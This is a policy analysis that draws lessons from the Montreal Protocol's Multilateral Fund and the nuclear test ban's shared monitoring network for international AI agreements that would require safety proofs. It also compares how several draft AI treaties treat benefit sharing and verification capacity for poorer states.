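These limits have two sensible exceptions. A country outside the treaty can still trade if the parties find that it complies fully with the controls and has submitted data to prove it. The restrictions on technology do not apply to equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or to technology that helps develop alternatives. An equivalent rule for a proof requirement would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to non-members but let anyone have proof checkers and training in formal verification.

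DeSombre argues that the trade limits worked only on countries that couldn't make the chemicals. Those countries could secure their supply by joining, but if China and India had stayed out, they could have supplied other non-members and formed a rival trading bloc. Chip restrictions would have the same weakness if any country able to make advanced chips stayed out of the agreement.

### How donors and recipients share votes

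The fund's Executive Committee, which approves projects, had 14 members when DeSombre wrote, seven from developing countries and seven from other countries. It decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. With all 14 voting, four members of either group can block a proposal, so donors need some recipients' support to impose conditions, as recipients need some donors' support to get money. The fund also needs a country's agreement before spending money there.

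The full meeting of the parties uses the same double majority to speed up the timetable for chemicals already under control. These adjustments bind all parties, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notification. Before 1990, the countries voting for an adjustment had to account for at least half of total consumption, which gave the largest users far more weight. A similar rule for AI would require the countries approving a new specification to together hold at least half of the world's computing power.

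Formal votes are rare under the protocol. According to a meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat, two Eastern European countries were competing in July 2026 for one seat on the treaty's Implementation Committee, which is separate from the fund's committee. An official warned that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the protocol's history. The fund's Executive Committee also works by consensus where it can, but it has refused requests. At its third meeting it rejected all the work programmes of the agencies that carry out the fund's projects, because they were confusing and overlapped. A fund for proofs would need a secretariat with enough technical skill to do the same, since an applicant could easily ask for money to prove something trivial.

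### Members, money and results

The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 countries joined the treaty in the year after the London meeting. The treaty had 170 members by September 1999 and now has 198, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Of these, 176 have accepted the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

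Developed countries had paid more than $847 million into the fund by early 1999, and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. Those projects were supposed to end the use of 119,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, and had achieved about a third of that. Some lag is normal because converting a factory takes time. Dialogue Earth reports that Chinese companies have since received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total. This implies that the fund had spent or committed roughly $3 billion by the time of that report.

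Members renew the fund every three years. For 2024–2026 they agreed on a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For 2027–2029 the treaty's technical panel estimated a need of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new and the rest was left over from earlier periods, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The total covers 41% to 58% of the estimated need. The leftover money suggests that the fund has had trouble spending its money, so the smaller sum may do less damage than the shortfall suggests. The settlement still shows that donors who promise to meet "all" agreed costs can decide how much to agree to.

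The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. That result answers DeSombre's main doubt in 2000, when she was unsure whether the large developing countries would ever stop producing them. She also worried that their growing output would let them demand more money. Malaysia had already said it would delay its CFC phase-out until more funding arrived.

### The price of patented substitutes

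The fund did less to make technology affordable. Down To Earth's *The gas game* reports that HFC-134a's patent holders asked prohibitive prices and that the fund would not pay for royalties or patents. Developing countries turned to HCFCs because they were cheaper, and are now phasing those out too, with money from the fund. *A case of myopia?*, from the same Indian magazine, describes access to Western technology as a nightmare for India's CFC producers, even though the fund was supposed to finance it.

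These accounts give India's side, and a company that has spent millions on research will want a return. But the episode shows that a bargain can pay for new machines and still leave the buyer dependent on whoever owns the design. In a treaty on proofs, donors could avoid the worst of this dependence by buying one licence for all members or by paying for an open prover.

### Fund, trade limits or cheaper substitutes

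World consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell by about 75% between 1986 and 1995, before developing countries had to cut anything. Nearly all of that fall must have come from rich countries, where governments set deadlines and companies found substitutes faster than they had expected. DuPont had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and resumed in 1986, when international limits became likely. By 1988 it and other companies were announcing competitively priced substitutes for uses such as electronics and food packaging. The United States also taxed CFCs so heavily that by the mid-1990s many ozone-depleting substances cost three times what they would have without the tax.

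The fund contributed little to those cuts, but it was probably a major reason China and India joined. The treaty already included the grace period and the trade limits in 1987, yet neither country joined until the parties had agreed on money. This sequence isn't conclusive, because the London meeting also changed several other things, including the clause on technology. Mexico, which made CFCs, signed before the fund existed.

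The measures also strengthened each other. Once the fund had brought in the big producers, a country outside the treaty had few places left to buy CFCs, so the trade limits gave it a much stronger reason to join. Cheaper substitutes then kept the bill low enough for donors to keep paying. States facing a proof requirement don't yet have anything like the substitutes DuPont could sell in 1988, and a fund can't pay for proofs that nobody knows how to produce.

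### Incremental costs for proofs

Suppose a hospital network in a poorer country has developed an AI system to control its ventilators, and an agreement requires a proof before the network can run the system. The network would have paid for development and ordinary testing anyway, so the incremental cost is the cost of writing a specification, validating a world model, finding the proof and having inspectors confirm that the installed system matches it. If the proof replaced some of the testing, the fund would subtract the saving.

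A refrigerator factory changes its equipment once, but the hospital has to repair the proof whenever the system changes, as the seL4 team did with its kernel. Say the first proof costs $2 million, the developer updates the system four times a year, and repairing the proof after each update costs a tenth as much. The repairs come to $800,000 a year, or $2.4 million over one three-year funding period, more than the first proof. By comparison, the Multilateral Fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), an average of about $1.9 million each.

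Donors would have good reason to ask which updates are necessary. A security repair clearly is, but a new feature might not be. A developer whose repairs are free also has no reason to design a system that is easy to prove safe again after a change. To give developers one, the fund could pay a fixed yearly sum for each approved system and let the developer keep whatever it doesn't spend.

A country that imports all its AI would have no developers to compensate, so a strict formula would give it almost nothing. It would still need people to read foreign specifications and check whether the world models fit local conditions. The Multilateral Fund partly meets this need, since Article 10 also lets it pay for country studies, training and workshops. A fund for proofs would have to spend a much larger share of its budget on these activities, and count a new national verification team as an eligible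 cost even if it replaces no existing team.

Recurring costs also make the three-year cycle riskier. A factory that has switched to a new refrigerant keeps its new machines if donors stop paying, but the hospital's system falls out of compliance at the next update if they stop paying for proofs. The hospital could keep running the last version that had a proof, but it would keep the faults that the update was meant to repair.

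## The nuclear test ban's shared monitoring data and software

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, mainly offers its signatories evidence from a worldwide network of sensors that records signs of nuclear explosions. Every signatory can have the recordings, the analysis and the software for redoing the analysis. A signatory with the staff to do so can repeat the assessment itself, whereas a state that only accepts Common Criteria certificates relies on another country's assessment. The treaty has no fund like the Montreal Protocol's to pay poorer members' costs.

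### A working system for a treaty that isn't in force

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size and for any purpose. It takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the last stage of the negotiations. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026) reports that nine of these ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

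The signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996 without waiting for these nine. The commission and its technical secretariat in Vienna were to build the monitoring system and run it provisionally. Both are usually called the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the name of the body that will replace them. The treaty had 188 signatories by November 2026, as the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

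A government gets the data by signing the treaty, and ratifying gives it no further access. The data therefore gives the states whose ratification matters most little incentive to ratify, but it has kept them involved. Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends their data to Vienna. The last American station was certified on 5 October 2026, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

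### From a tremor to a bulletin

The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how far construction had progressed by the end of 2025.

| Station type | Planned | Certified | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Vibrations in the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | The same, to refine the location of an event |
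| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 of the stations, gases such as xenon |

An underground explosion reaches the analysts in Vienna as follows.

1. Each seismic station sends its recordings to the International Data Centre over a closed network of satellite and land links, with a code that lets the recipient confirm where they came from.
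2. Software separates possible signals from background noise and groups those that seem to come from the same event.
3. It works out the location from the arrival times. If the waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and reach one station 50 seconds before another, the source is 400 kilometres nearer to the first. Each further station narrows down the possible places.
4. The centre sends the automatic results to the signatories, then repeats the calculation as more data arrive.
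5. Analysts review the events, correct the software's mistakes and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

Radioactivity takes longer to arrive because the wind has to carry it to a station. The centre then uses weather data to estimate where it could have come from. Signatories can get the raw recordings as well as the finished bulletin, so they can start their own analysis before the centre finishes.

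### What a state without seismologists receives

Each signatory can designate a national data centre to receive the data and advise its government. The centre is usually an existing earthquake institute or radiation agency, so a small country doesn't need to create a new institution.

The CTBTO gives these centres a free software package called NDC in a Box. Villagran-Herrera, who works for the organisation, says it can replicate the Vienna centre's results and lets users apply their own criteria to the data. A national analyst who thinks the Vienna centre wrongly dismissed a weak signal can therefore include it and see whether the conclusion changes. *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future*, by Keda, Graham and Villagrán, also lists online tools for tracing airborne radioactivity, a forum for experts and a training portal.

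States with few resources can get equipment too. In 2025 the organisation installed computer systems in ten countries, including Djibouti, Eswatini, Solomon Islands and Yemen. About 560 people attended its 24 training events for national centres and station operators that year, and some of the events were in French or Spanish. The organisation also paid for 16 experts, from countries such as Bolivia, Ghana and Madagascar, to attend the working group where signatories discuss verification. A similarly small programme would help accepting states comment on Common Criteria drafts.

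The treaty's protocol also provides for expert technical analysis. A state will be able to ask the CTBTO to study a particular event more closely, for instance by comparing its waves with those of earlier events. The CTBTO is still preparing the software for this.

By the end of 2025, 22 states also had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings, and researchers can apply for free access. These other uses probably help poorer countries keep their analysts. Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, points out that there have been fewer than a dozen nuclear explosions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. Analysts who looked only for explosions would have almost nothing to do, but they can also study earthquakes, which happen all the time.

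### Who pays and who uses the data

The CTBTO's 2025 budget was $139.3 million, with the euro portion converted at one dollar to the euro. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the organization's total resources since 1997 at about $3.15 billion, about 80% of which went to verification.

Signatories share the budget according to the United Nations scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership. The lowest rate is 0.001%, which would be about $1,400 a year. A poor country paying that amount gets the same recordings as the United States. The United States and China, the two largest contributors, each pay about a fifth of the budget, and neither has ratified the treaty.

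This dependence is becoming a problem. By the end of 2025, signatories had paid about 84% of that year's contributions, down from about 94% a year earlier. Only 104 had paid in full, and the shortfall was roughly $22 million. The poorest states owe too little to explain much of the shortfall, so at least one large contributor must have been behind. The signatories froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, even though much of the equipment is reaching the end of its life.

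Some of the help for poorer states also depends on voluntary funding. A European Union grant supports the experts' programme, the campaign to set up national data centres and the upkeep of some auxiliary seismic stations. Under the treaty, host countries pay to run auxiliary stations, which the CTBTO describes as a significant challenge for developing countries. Two stations in Indonesia resumed operations only in 2025.

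A few rich members supply some of the software. The United States and Norway have donated programs to the Vienna centre, and France helps develop another. Because the United States and France have nuclear weapons, a suspicious government might want to examine the software before relying on it. Experts from 25 national centres tested a new American interface, but they were assessing how well it worked for analysts, not whether it was secure.

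The CTBTO counted about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states in August 2025, an average of 13 per state. The other 34 signatories had no access, and some states with access made little use of it. *NDC-in-a-Box* (2013) reported that 123 states had a national data centre. That number has presumably grown, because a campaign begun in 2022 has helped 17 states establish or revive one. No current total seems to be available.

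Signatories still don't make equal use of the monitoring data, even after almost thirty years of free and equal access and training for more than 12,700 people. A signatory may reasonably have other priorities, especially if it's far from any likely test site. But the same could happen with safety proofs, and a country that never examined the proof files would have no independent assessment of the systems running in its own hospitals.

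### North Korea's test of September 2017

North Korea's sixth and largest nuclear test shows how the system works when the signal is strong. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) records that the first automatic detection, at 03:30 UTC on 3 September, used 36 seismic stations. Member states could get the data immediately, the first automatic analysis about an hour later, and more refined results within four and six hours.

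Analysts later raised the initial magnitude estimate of 5.8 to 6.1. On 5 September they issued the reviewed bulletin, which drew on 131 seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station. It narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres around the known test site. For North Korea's first test in 2006, which was much smaller and took place when fewer stations were working, the area was 880 square kilometres.

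The organisation called the event consistent with a man-made explosion. It said it could classify the explosion as nuclear only after detecting the corresponding radioactivity in the air, and it never did. Stations had picked up xenon about 55 days after the 2013 test. Its analysts also found a second, much weaker event eight and a half minutes after the first. They ruled out another explosion, and by April 2018 the evidence suggested that the cavity left by the blast had collapsed.

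Under the treaty, member states and their national centres decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The secretariat in Vienna provides the data and describes what they are consistent with. This probably makes it easier for rival powers to host stations and pay for the system, because the secretariat can't rule that any of them broke the treaty. But each government needs someone who can turn a technical description into advice, or it will have to follow an ally's opinion.

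North Korea had announced the test, so the missing radioactivity hardly mattered. If it had claimed the event was a very large conventional explosion, governments would have had to judge how plausible that was.

### What a small state could establish

Ireland is a good example because it has its own earthquake sensors but isn't a nuclear power. The Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies, which is Ireland's national data centre, reported in its notice *3rd September 2017* (2017) that the Irish network's recordings of the event were consistent with North Korea's announcement of a nuclear test.

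Stations in Ireland are close together compared with their distance from Korea, so by themselves they would give only a rough location. With the shared recordings and NDC in a Box, Irish analysts could calculate a precise one and compare it with results from outside the treaty system. CTBTO's statement on the day of the test (2017) gave an automatic estimate of latitude 41.3 and longitude 129.1. The US Geological Survey's public entry, *M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion* (2017), gives a location about seven kilometres away, which is as close as figures rounded to a tenth of a degree can be expected to match. *Seismological Investigations of the 2017 North Korean Nuclear Test*, a study by Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues from three German institutions, also placed the explosion inside the test site, at a depth of 0.6 kilometres.

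A small state could therefore have established for itself, within days, that a large explosion had occurred at a particular place. Anyone trying to fool it would have had to falsify recordings from many countries, including the state's own. The state could not have shown that the explosion was nuclear, but neither could the organisation's radionuclide stations.

A state doesn't need expertise in every area. The Belgian National Data Centre concentrates on radioactivity, according to its *Summary of activities in 2023*, and can use other countries' published work on seismic signals. Small states could divide the work of reading safety specifications in a similar way, with one group studying medical systems and another power grids.

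### Faint signals and silent stations

The system helps a small state much less when the signal is weak. The CTBTO says the system can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The original aim was 1,000 tons. But the treaty also bans smaller explosions, and Floyd told Chernenko that the system will never be able to detect yields close to zero.

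In February 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of carrying out a small test on 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by PS23, a shared-network station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from China's test site. Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold difference in wave size, so this event's waves were roughly 2,000 times smaller than those of 2017. Yeaw claimed China had set off the device in a large underground chamber to muffle it. China called the accusation entirely unfounded.

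The CTBTO confirmed that PS23 had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said this data alone was not enough to determine their cause with confidence. Yeaw had also looked at "additional data". If that data came from American intelligence, most governments can't examine it and would have to decide how far to trust Washington. The shared recordings still helped, because any signatory could see that they were inconclusive.

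In such disputes, the treaty lets a state ask another to explain an event, and members can send inspectors if the answer is unsatisfactory. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia in November 2026. EFE's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China* notes that no real inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force. The nine missing ratifications therefore matter most when the monitoring data are inconclusive.

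A host country can also stop sending data. In August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations went silent in the days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. Station operators blamed communication problems, while a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Network statistics can't show how often countries withhold data. The primary seismic stations supplied about 88% of expected data in 2024, but that figure doesn't distinguish broken instruments from those switched off deliberately. Losing a few seismic stations does little harm when more than a hundred others record the same event, but a missing radionuclide station is harder to replace because few others may lie in the path of the wind.

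### A common archive for proofs

The closest equivalent for a proof requirement would be an archive that every party could use. A developer would deposit the specification, the world model, the proof and a digital fingerprint of the system the proof covers. The archive's staff would run several independent proof checkers and publish the results. Any government could download the same files and verify the proof with its own checker, much as an analyst in Dublin can redo the calculations made in Vienna.

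The staff would report which checkers had accepted the proof, without declaring the system safe. Governments would still judge the specification and the world model themselves, and local measurements would serve the same purpose as Ireland's seismographs. A small state would be in a stronger position to check a proof than it is to interpret seismic data under the test ban, because sound checkers shouldn't disagree about a proof, whereas seismologists may disagree about a faint signal.

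The monitoring network can reveal an unannounced test because waves from an explosion cross borders whether or not the government responsible wants them to. The archive would contain only what developers put in it, which is a serious weakness. A company or government running a powerful AI system without a proof would deposit nothing, and the parties would need another way to find out, such as inspecting data centres or tracking chips.

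Secrecy would also be harder to manage, because a formal model of an AI system or a power grid reveals far more than a recording of distant tremors. The CTBTO limits its data to authorised users and makes researchers sign a contract. An archive could do the same, but with users in 150 countries, its secrets would probably leak before long. Parties might have to publish the specifications and checkers, and let foreign experts examine the most sensitive models only at a secure site.

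Under the test ban, nothing happens automatically when a government concludes that a test took place, but under a proof requirement somebody must decide whether a system may run. If each state decides for its own territory, it keeps control, but developers would face many separate reviews, and states without reviewers would probably copy a larger neighbour's decision.

An archive could spend most of its budget on people and computing time, because it wouldn't need stations in Antarctica or cables on the seabed. Two reviewers in each of 150 countries, at $100,000 a year each, would cost $30 million, a little over a fifth of the CTBTO's regular budget. The reviewers would also need enough work to keep their skills. If the archive accepted proofs about ordinary software, such as railway signalling or medical devices, they could practise on those between reviews of AI systems, as seismologists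 practise on earthquakes between nuclear tests.

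## What draft AI agreements offer to states that join

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit powerful AI. None of the three examined here requires a formal proof, but all would bind countries that build no frontier AI. They offer those countries less than signatories of the nuclear test ban receive. In the strictest draft, the main reward for joining is permission to keep and buy AI chips. A 2023 draft treaty has one sentence about sharing benefits, and a 2025 draft has no benefit clause.

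### Permission to keep chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, propose halting progress towards superintelligence. They define this as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval.

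Members and outsiders would differ most in what they could buy.

| Goods | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the United States and China both agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips | No restriction | Only with the coalition's authorisation |

The last row covers every chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, so it could include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

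Members would also keep the chips they already have, under supervision. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. The chips would still belong to their owner, who could use them remotely. Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission, and the draft encourages research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

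These rules easily allow a member to train a small prover. Zhang and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 examples from seL4's proofs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 600 times below the level at which a member would need permission. A ministry could repeat the training with a downloaded model and a few chips.

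Stronger provers are a harder case. Companies could keep running models they had trained before the agreement, but nobody could train a new one on the same scale. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above the limit at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. Developers have published many of these, so any country can download them. For the rest, the draft gives members no access without the owner's consent. The draft would therefore give the owners of the best unpublished models a lead that nobody else could lawfully close, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off date did for the five nuclear-weapon states.

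A country with no AI data centres gains nothing from being allowed to keep them, and a presumption of approval helps it only if it can afford the chips. It could also stay outside and rent computing power from data centres in member countries, though Scher and colleagues mention that a stricter version could ban such rentals, and even online access to AI models. But joining would be cheap, because only members of the coalition's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay for its regular budget.

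### Who has to help whom

The draft contains several duties to assist, all concerning enforcement and verification. Members must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence. They must also support research into better ways of monitoring chips and help verify that scientists are obeying the restrictions on AI research. No article obliges anyone to supply technology, money or training, so a poor member would have to help develop verification tools without any right to receive them.

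The preamble to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access" to AI's benefits. They modelled it on the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. Preserving access is a smaller aim than making benefits available to all, since it does nothing for people who have no access now. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join, and using sanctions where stronger incentives are necessary. As a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, they describe a path to the agreement on which governments would pool resources and invest in shared research infrastructure.

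The presumption of approval for chip sales does not guarantee that a member can buy chips, because the coalition's technical body must approve every transfer and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from both countries must be present and give written approval. Either country could therefore block purchases or training runs by a member with which it is on bad terms.

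Such a member would have little recourse. It could raise a concern, and the other party would have to reply within five days. The dispute would then go to the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, so a complaint against one of its two founding members could not succeed without that member's agreement. The council can also amend the whole agreement by consensus, and it doesn't have to adopt amendments that other members recommend.

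Members would also have unequal access to information. The technical body must give everything it learns to the United States and China, while its director decides whether other members see the details. Unlike signatories of the test ban, a small member could not redo the analysis itself, so it would have to trust the United States and China or rely on its own intelligence service.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge and defend this imbalance. They argue that any agreement needs the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They also leave room for other countries to join the council. These arguments are reasonable for an emergency measure against extinction, which is how they see the agreement. They would be less persuasive for a proof requirement, which might last for decades and would need specifications that suit many different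 societies.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, either put its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the council's control or make them permanently inoperable. The rule is meant to stop a country from building up an AI industry as a member and then leaving to race for superintelligence, but it also covers chips the country bought before it joined. Governments that found the American fuel offer of 2004 hard to reverse would probably dislike this rule even more.

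### One sentence in the compute-cap treaty

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban at the same level, 10²⁴ FLOP. In Article VII of the treaty, every party explicitly promises to collaborate in good faith on "effective measures" to ensure that the potential benefits of safe AI are distributed globally.

The article requires parties only to collaborate on distribution measures, not to distribute anything. The obligation is the same for Malawi as for the United States, and it has no set amount or deadline. A party that feels cheated can only negotiate or use another peaceful means that both sides accept, though governments could also complain at the conference the treaty provides for in Geneva at least once a year.

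The wording is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to negotiate on disarmament than to its more specific Article IV. The benefits would also go to all countries, whether or not they joined. That is generous, and probably right if the aim is to reduce poverty, but it fails as an inducement to join because a government could refuse the limits and still expect its share.

Article VII covers the benefits of "safe and beneficial" AI systems, which most naturally means products such as medical software, and doesn't mention verification. Yet members would need assurance tools, because above the treaty's lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, developers must show that they follow suitable safeguards. Miotti's examples include estimates of the probability of harm and third-party audits, and a country without auditors would have to find some abroad.

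The treaty commits its parties to negotiate an international agency, and a short template arguably has to leave the details to later talks. But Miotti lists the agency's tasks as enforcement, research on controlling powerful AI and adjusting the thresholds, with no mention of helping poorer members.

### Incentives that never became clauses

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and recommended a treaty of its own. Under it, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine any model above a computing threshold during its development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the work.

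The review describes three incentives for joining. Countries could pool money and talent in a joint research laboratory, share AI resources and technology with states that are behind, or restrict trade with states that stay out. The treaty the paper recommends includes none of these. Its provisions cover thresholds, audits, reporting by cloud companies, and verification. The paper expressly declines to exempt an international research institute from the rules, and it leaves global inequality outside its scope.

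This treaty would nevertheless come closest to a proof requirement, because the institutes could ask a developer for a safety case showing that risks stay below a stated level. The approach is modelled on nuclear regulation, where the American regulator set a goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. A government with no institute could not judge such a case itself or easily rely on someone else's judgement. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Ziosi and others, who recommend regional institutes for countries without the necessary expertise. Ziosi and others also point out that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so institutes would have to recognise one another's results.

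A regional institute would provide real verification capacity, and it is the most useful idea for weaker states in any of the three texts. But the idea appears only in the review, so a government that signed the treaty as recommended would have no claim to an institute.

The review by Scholefield and colleagues cites *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Dennis and others, for the point that leading states may have a selfish reason to share benefits, since doing so could increase their share of the world market. That motive makes a promise to share more believable, but it also affects what gets shared. A company looking for customers has much more reason to offer cheap access to its AI products than to pay for foreign engineers who might find fault with them.

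A state worried about dependence should generally prefer money to chips or access to a strong model. Chips or model access would help it produce proofs but not validate a world model, which requires paying staff and buying instruments.

| Question | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes what to whom? | Members normally approve chip sales to one another | All parties owe good-faith collaboration on sharing benefits | No benefit clause |
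| By when? | No deadline | No deadline | – |
| What if it doesn't arrive? | Complaint to a council of the United States and China | Negotiation, or other means the parties choose | – |
| Does it cover verification tools? | Members support their development, with no right to receive them | Not mentioned | Regional institutes, in the review only |

How to get states to join AI agreements remains unsettled. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on four possible ways of governing AI, lists it among the unsolved problems.

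### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out the most explicit bargain, modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI as Eisenhower used the American lead in nuclear technology, to promote good uses and reduce the dangers. In an interview with Lawfare, he named safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation as the three pillars. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies of essential inputs, such as advanced chips, to countries that don't take part.

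Unlike the MIRI draft, this plan makes benefit sharing one of the members' three main commitments, but it would be harder to carry out than the restrictions on chip exports. Governments already know how to restrict exports and could start within weeks. To share benefits, they would have to decide what to share and who pays, and legislatures would have to approve the money. If the restrictions came first, countries outside the group would face them long before they saw any benefits. A fairer agreement would start both on the same day, or make the restrictions depend on the first payments.

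The offer also depends on who leads the coalition. The MIRI coalition includes China, so an outsider would have few places left to buy advanced chips. A coalition of American allies would leave China free to sell to anyone, and Scher and colleagues note that China already has a domestic supply chain producing some notable AI chips. This would weaken the restrictions, but countries with two possible suppliers might get better terms from both, as with uranium enrichment.

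Emery-Xu and others see a risk that any such club would deepen the divide between its members and everyone else, according to Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). They propose an alternative, "NPT+", which would allow advanced AI to spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and ways of sharing the benefits.

After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and others think Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and that they conclude rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A requirement for safety proofs that only American companies could produce would raise the same suspicion, even if the proofs were sound.

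### Certifying whole countries

In 2023, Trager and others proposed using trade rather than gifts to encourage states to join. Under their plan, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organisation would set standards and certify countries whose regulation met them. To be certified, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Companies would need a licence to train models above a computing threshold, and cloud providers could turn away anyone without one.

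The pressure to join would come from the size of the market. The European Union's AI Act already keeps AI systems that break its rules out of the EU's internal market. If the United States and China both joined a similar scheme, few countries would be able to stay outside. Hoffman and others found in 2022 that international treaties had been more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms, which is some evidence for relying on trade rather than promises. However, governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, so enforcement may explain less of these treaties' success than the comparison suggests.

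The organisation would certify countries rather than products, which is important for states without verification capacity. Suppose a company in Ghana had a hospital AI system with a valid safety proof, but Ghana's regulator had no staff to enforce the international standard. Any foreign customer could check the proof, but certified countries would still have to restrict trade in the product because Ghana had no certificate. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, the company could use a laboratory abroad.

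Certifying countries has one advantage for poorer states. They would need a competent regulator and a law, which many of them could put in place sooner than they could train specialists in formal proofs. They would have this advantage only if the standard let a regulator rely on proofs checked elsewhere. If every country had to assess proofs with its own experts, certification would lead to the exclusion that states fear.

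Members owe one another market access, which has the advantage of needing no budget. If a member broke this promise, exporters would notice at the border the same day. But market access is worth most to countries that already have AI products to sell. A country that only imports AI would join mainly to avoid losing its supply, and the trade rule would not give it people able to examine what it buys.

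### Spreading danger, creating dependence and breaking promises

Sharing technology can spread the capabilities that an agreement is meant to contain. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series Hatz wrote with the blogger behind The Next Frontier, finds that Eisenhower's programme did this in some cases, though it also helped create the IAEA.

The MIRI draft treats chips differently from the equipment that makes them. A chip is useful for only a few years and inspectors can watch it, whereas a chip factory could supply a country long after that country left the agreement. An agreement could divide verification tools in a similar way, giving proof checkers to everyone and offering the strongest provers only for supervised use.

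Supervised use leads to dependence, though. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, praises Chips for Peace as a chance to promote collaboration by "leveraging technological dependencies". A dependent government would probably call that a threat. The MIRI draft's permitted methods of monitoring chips include remote switches that would let the Executive Council disable the chips if it could not verify compliance. A hospital whose diagnostic system ran on those chips would then lose the system through no fault of its own.

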